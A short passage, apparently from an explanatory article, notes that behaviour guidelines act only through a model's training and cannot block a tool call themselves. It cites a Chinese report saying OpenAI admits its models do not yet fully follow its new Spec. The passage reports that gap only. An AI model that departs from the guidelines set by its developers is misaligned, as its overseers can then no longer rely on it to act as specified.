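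Neither document can stop a tool call by itself, because both work through the model's training. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully behave as the new Spec describes and that it is exploring new ways to train them.
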